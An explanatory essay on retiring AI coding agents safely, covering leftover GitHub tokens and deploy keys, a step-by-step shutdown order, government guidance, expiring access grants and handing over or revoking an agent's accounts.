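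An operator that retires an agent often starts by deleting its code or switching off its server, but the code host continues to accept the agent's tokens until they expire or someone revokes them.

tianpan.co's *Credentials Residue*, a blog post, gives the example of a meeting-summary agent whose app could still read a company's Google Workspace six months after the company had dropped it. The post estimates that deleting the code removes "maybe a fifth" of what an agent created. It has no data for that fraction, but the explanation is convincing. The parts of an ordinary web feature are mostly in its repository, while an agent also collects things as it runs, such as a search index or a connection to a new tool, which no deployment file lists.

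Stopping payment doesn't close a free GitHub account either, because it has no bill. Under GitHub's terms, the account holder must cancel it from the settings page, and GitHub won't cancel an account in response to an email or phone call. Somebody therefore has to cancel it while they still have the login.

Some access outlasts the app that created it. Deploy keys, for example, belong to a repository and cannot have an expiry date, according to GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy [GA]* (2024). A deploy key with write access can perform the same actions as an organisation member with admin access. Whether the key survives depends on the credential that created it, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys*.

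| Credential that created the deploy key | Does the key survive? |
|---|---|
| Personal access token | No, if the owner deletes the token; yes, if they only regenerate it |
| OAuth app token | No, revoking the token deletes the key |
| GitHub App user access token | Yes, after revocation |
| GitHub App installation token | Yes, even after somebody uninstalls or deletes the app |

A project could uninstall a vendor's app and reasonably believe that the vendor's access had ended, while a deploy key created by the app still worked. An app can create deploy keys only if it has permission to administer the repository, which a coding agent rarely needs. Organisations created since late October 2024 also block deploy keys by default, but older ones allow them unless an owner has changed the setting.

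### A shutdown in eight steps

The following procedure is for an operator that closes an agent's account deliberately and still controls it.

1. Stop the agent and its scheduled jobs, but leave its machine and files intact.
2. List every grant and key, including registry tokens, app private keys, deploy keys and keys for cloud and AI services. List every project where the account has a role.
3. Remove the account's permissions at those projects and registries. Delete its deploy keys and any trusted publishing arrangement that only the agent used.
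4. Revoke the credentials, including the authorisations that customers gave the operator's apps.
5. Delete the app registrations.
6. Tell the projects what access the account had, when it ended and what they should check themselves.
7. Keep the domain and its mailbox.
8. Save the logs and a record of the shutdown somewhere else, and only then erase the machine.

The operator stops the agent first because a running agent may create new keys while somebody is listing the existing credentials. The operator has to finish the list before revoking anything because a revoked token can no longer be used to find out which repositories it reached. If the operator deletes an app's registration too early, it also loses the easiest way to find out who had installed the app.

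The operator should remove the account's permissions before revoking its credentials, because a role belongs to the account, not to a token. If the operator revoked every token but left the write role in place, anyone who later recovered the account through its mailbox would also get that role. The order also matters for deploy keys. The operator may be able to delete the keys it made while the app is still installed, but once it is uninstalled, each project's administrators have to find them.

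The operator can do much of the customers' work in the fourth step. GitHub lets the owner of an OAuth app revoke a user's authorisation of the app, which also cancels the tokens issued under that authorisation. So a company such as Clockwise or Codegen doesn't have to rely on every customer reading a closing notice, at least for grants on GitHub.

Projects that depend on the agent also need a warning before a planned closure, so that they can find a replacement. The message in the sixth step is still useful because it can report that access has ended, and a project may find a key that the operator missed.

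The operator should keep the domain registered after everything else has shut down, since a stranger who registers it can receive the old accounts' password resets. The operator can move those accounts to an email address on another domain and renew the old domain for several years in advance. This costs little compared with the other expenses of closing a company, but somebody has to do it before the money runs out.

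Logs need care because they may contain customers' data. The tianpan.co post describes engineers copying real conversations into a test set, where the copies remain even after a customer asks for their data to be deleted. A record of which actions the agent took, and when, is enough for most investigations. If the operator has to keep full session logs, a named person should be responsible for deleting them on a set date.

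If somebody may have stolen a credential, the operator should instead revoke everything it can find at once and complete the list afterwards, even if some information is lost. A shutdown is simpler than replacing credentials, which went wrong at Trivy, because there are no new tokens for a thief to steal.

Making the list is likely to take longest. The post recommends giving each agent an identifier and putting it in the name or label of every resource at creation, so that an operator can find most of them with a search. It also recommends making a named person, not a team, responsible for each agent. Both steps are easy when an agent is new but tedious to add later.

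### Delete the account or keep it?

The procedure leaves an empty account. Deleting it would eventually let a stranger take its user name and would make its history harder to trace, as in the Fedora case. Deletion also frees the email address for another account, according to GitHub's *About moving your work to an organization*. If the account is the only owner of an organisation, somebody must transfer or delete the organisation before deleting the account.

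Keeping the account avoids these problems, but GitHub's rules make that slightly awkward. A person may have only one free machine account, so anyone who keeps a retired one can't have a free replacement. GitHub also prohibits holding an inactive account name for future use and may remove or rename the account. The rule is presumably not meant for accounts with years of merged changes, but the policy makes no explicit exception for retired accounts.

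Rather than deleting an account that other projects once trusted, it seems better to remove its roles and tokens, have a named person hold its second factor, and mark it as retired on its profile. An account that only commented on a few issues can be deleted.

### What governments recommend

Official guidance offers little on retiring AI agents. The most prominent document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but has no stage for retiring them.

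Some of its recommendations would still help. The agencies advise organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key not listed. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and an expiry time on any authority an agent delegates.

The registry would work well inside one company, where removing an agent from the list could block all its keys. It would be much less effective for a GitHub account, because GitHub doesn't check the operator's registry before accepting a token. An agent could be missing from both the registry and the list of running agents and still have write access to someone else's project.

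The Australian government has separate rules for its own agencies that cover retiring an agent. Its *Decommission* requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and resources. The government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* lists lingering access and unintended agent activity among the risks of late decommissioning. The requirements don't specifically mention grants at outside services, which are the easiest to forget. An agency that removed the logs too quickly could destroy the only evidence of an earlier hijack.

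The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It suggests that SCIM, an existing standard for creating and removing identities across several systems, could also be used to revoke agents' identities.

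The proposed project would begin with agents inside companies and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Its initial scope would therefore not cover an open-source project that receives pull requests from an unknown operator's agent. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a 10 November conference session on NIST's next steps.

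### Access that ends unless somebody renews it

A shutdown procedure is useless if nobody is left to follow it. Expiring access ends automatically unless a named person renews it. That person should work for the receiving project, since the operator's staff may have left.

Suppose 200 projects have each given an agent the write role, and a maintainer at each project must renew it every 30 days or every 365 days. In the table, a renewal takes five minutes and busy maintainers miss 1% of the renewals they meant to make. Both figures are invented for the example.

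| | Every 30 days | Every 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a forgotten grant survives | 30 days | 365 days |
| Average time, if the operator closes on a random day | 15 days | About 6 months |
| Renewals a year across 200 projects | About 2,433 | 200 |
| Total time spent renewing | About 203 hours | About 17 hours |
| Grants that lapse by mistake each year | About 24 | 2 |

The 203 hours would be five weeks' work for one person, but about an hour a year for each of 200 projects. Mistaken expiry may be a bigger problem. If the agent delivers security fixes, a maintainer who is on holiday and doesn't renew its role could delay one. A project can reduce the harm by sending reminders and letting the role lapse to read access, so the agent can still propose changes from a fork.

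The longest survival times apply only if nobody renews a grant that should have ended. A maintainer who gets the same request every month may approve it without checking whether the operator still exists. If the maintainer has a 50% chance of noticing at each renewal that the operator is gone, the grant survives for 45 days on average, with 15 days before the first renewal and 30 days after it.

This is still much better than a yearly review by somebody who always notices, which leaves the grant in place for about 182 days on average. The monthly reviewer would have to be very careless to do worse:

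15 + 30 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* = 182.5, so *p* ≈ 0.15

Here *p* is the chance that the reviewer notices at each renewal. Monthly renewal is better if *p* is above about 15%. The calculation assumes that reviews are independent, but a person who approves by habit in March will probably do the same in April. The renewal request should therefore show information that can change, such as the operator's current owner, the agent's last activity and the permissions it has used.

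An attacker can get around an expiry date if the account can renew its own access, as a thief can with stolen refresh tokens. Emailing a renewal link to the operator has the same weakness, because anyone who buys the operator's domain would receive it. The maintainer should have to renew access from their own account, with a second factor, and the agent should not have permission to change the expiry date.

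Ninety days is a reasonable middle ground for accounts that can merge or publish. It would require about 811 renewals a year in the example, and npm already imposes the same limit on publishing tokens. GitHub roles don't normally expire on their own. A project could schedule a job to remove them, but the job would need an administrator's credential, and leaving that in place is more dangerous than leaving the role. For a project with one or two agents, a recurring reminder in the maintainers' calendar is safer.

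### Handing the account to a new owner

Users may not assign their rights under GitHub's terms without GitHub's written consent, and GitHub may permanently suspend an account for an attempt to sell the account's name. The owner of an app, however, can transfer its registration with a few clicks in GitHub's settings. Someone who buys the whole company may not need to transfer anything, because the same company still holds the account.

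The fairest rule for projects would be that each one has to approve the new owner before the agent can continue. GitHub could add this rule to app transfers fairly easily, since it processes them. It couldn't reliably enforce it when a company changes owners or somebody passes on a password, because nothing changes in GitHub's records.

A stricter version would remove all permissions on transfer and make the new owner request them again. This is safer if maintainers don't read their notifications, but every customer's agent would stop working on the same day. It would also give sellers a reason to hand over the login quietly instead of using the official transfer. The interruption seems worth it for an account that can publish releases, but notifying maintainers and giving them an easy way to refuse is probably enough for one that only comments on pull requests.

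An operator can avoid some of the problem by handing over code instead of the account, because the buyer then gets the agent's code without the roles the account earned in other people's projects. GitHub stopped letting users convert a personal account into an organisation in January 2026. Its *Deprecation of user to organization account transformation* (2026) tells them to move selected repositories and keep the personal account. GitHub's *Transferring a repository* explains that the new organisation's default permissions then apply to the code, so the seller should check that these don't give every member write access.

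GitHub lets users name a successor in advance to manage their repositories if they no longer can. GitHub's *Access to repositories* specifies that the successor must present a death certificate and wait 7 days, or present an obituary and wait 21 days. The successor can then archive or transfer the user's public repositories, but can't log in to the account. GitHub also accepts requests about a dead user's account from next of kin and other authorised people, who may include a collaborator or business partner.

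This would help if the solo founder behind an agent died, but not if a company went bankrupt, because there would be no death certificate. The limit on the successor's powers is still a good model. In its contracts with customers, an operator could name an outside person whose only power was to shut the agent down. An attacker could steal much less from that person than from someone who had inherited the login.

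The operator could also split a recovery key among several parties so that none can use it alone. In a two-of-three split using Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each of the three parties gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret. One point is not enough to narrow down the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

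A recovery key can be split into three shares, held by the operator, a lawyer and an open-source foundation, so that any two shares rebuild it. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, the chance that fewer than two can respond is 2.8%. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.7%. These figures assume the risks are independent, which they wouldn't be if the lawyer kept their share on the operator's servers. This method suits a recovery key that people need once, but not a key that an unattended agent uses for every action, because the agent couldn't wait for two holders to meet each time. Whoever combines the shares gets the whole key, so they should use it only on a clean machine and then replace it.

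Under its package name policy, PEP 541, the Python package registry PyPI considers a project abandoned only if its owner can't be reached, it has had no release for twelve months and the owner shows no activity on the project's home page. An agent that kept publishing small updates after its operator had gone could therefore prevent the project from ever counting as abandoned. GitHub is stricter and won't release an account name just because the account looks inactive; it considers only trademark complaints. This protects dormant owners, but maintainers can't use the policy to reclaim the name of an agent whose operator is gone.

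### Who can act when the operator doesn't answer

A receiving project's administrators can protect it without the operator's help. They can remove the account's role, uninstall its app and delete its deploy keys. Any token the operator still has then allows only what any stranger could do there.

| Who | What they can end | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| A receiving project's administrator | The account's access to that project | Its access to every other project |
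| A user who authorised the operator's app | The app's ability to act as that user | Other users' authorisations |
| An organisation that uses single sign-on | Chosen types of token's access to its protected resources | The same tokens' access elsewhere |
| Whoever now controls the app | Users' authorisations and the registration | Deploy keys the app made |
| Anyone with a copy of a token | That token | Deploy keys and the app's private keys |
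| GitHub | The whole account | Keys for other companies' services |

GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced in August that organisation administrators could cut off one kind of credential, such as personal access tokens, without affecting the rest. Before that, only the larger enterprise accounts could cut off credentials in bulk, and they had to cut off all of a user's credentials at once. The change mainly helps companies, because many volunteer projects don't use single sign-on.

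GitHub's *Revocation* describes a service that lets anyone with a copy of a valid token cancel it without identifying themselves. In March, GitHub (2026) extended the service from personal access tokens to those of OAuth apps and GitHub Apps, including refresh tokens. It accepts 60 requests an hour with up to 1,000 tokens in each, so one person could cancel 60,000 tokens in an hour.

An insolvency administrator who found a failed operator's token database could therefore cancel the customers' tokens without the operator's login. An engineer with an old backup could do the same, and so could an operator whose only server had been seized. A thief could also use the service to interrupt a working agent, because GitHub can't restore a cancelled token, but this is less harmful than most other uses of a stolen token.

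Receiving projects usually can't use this service because they never see the operator's tokens. Only GitHub can end an unresponsive operator's access to a thousand projects at once. Its terms let it suspend any account immediately, with or without notice, but set no deadline for responding to a report. A maintainer who suspects that an operator is gone should therefore remove the account from their own project before reporting it to GitHub.
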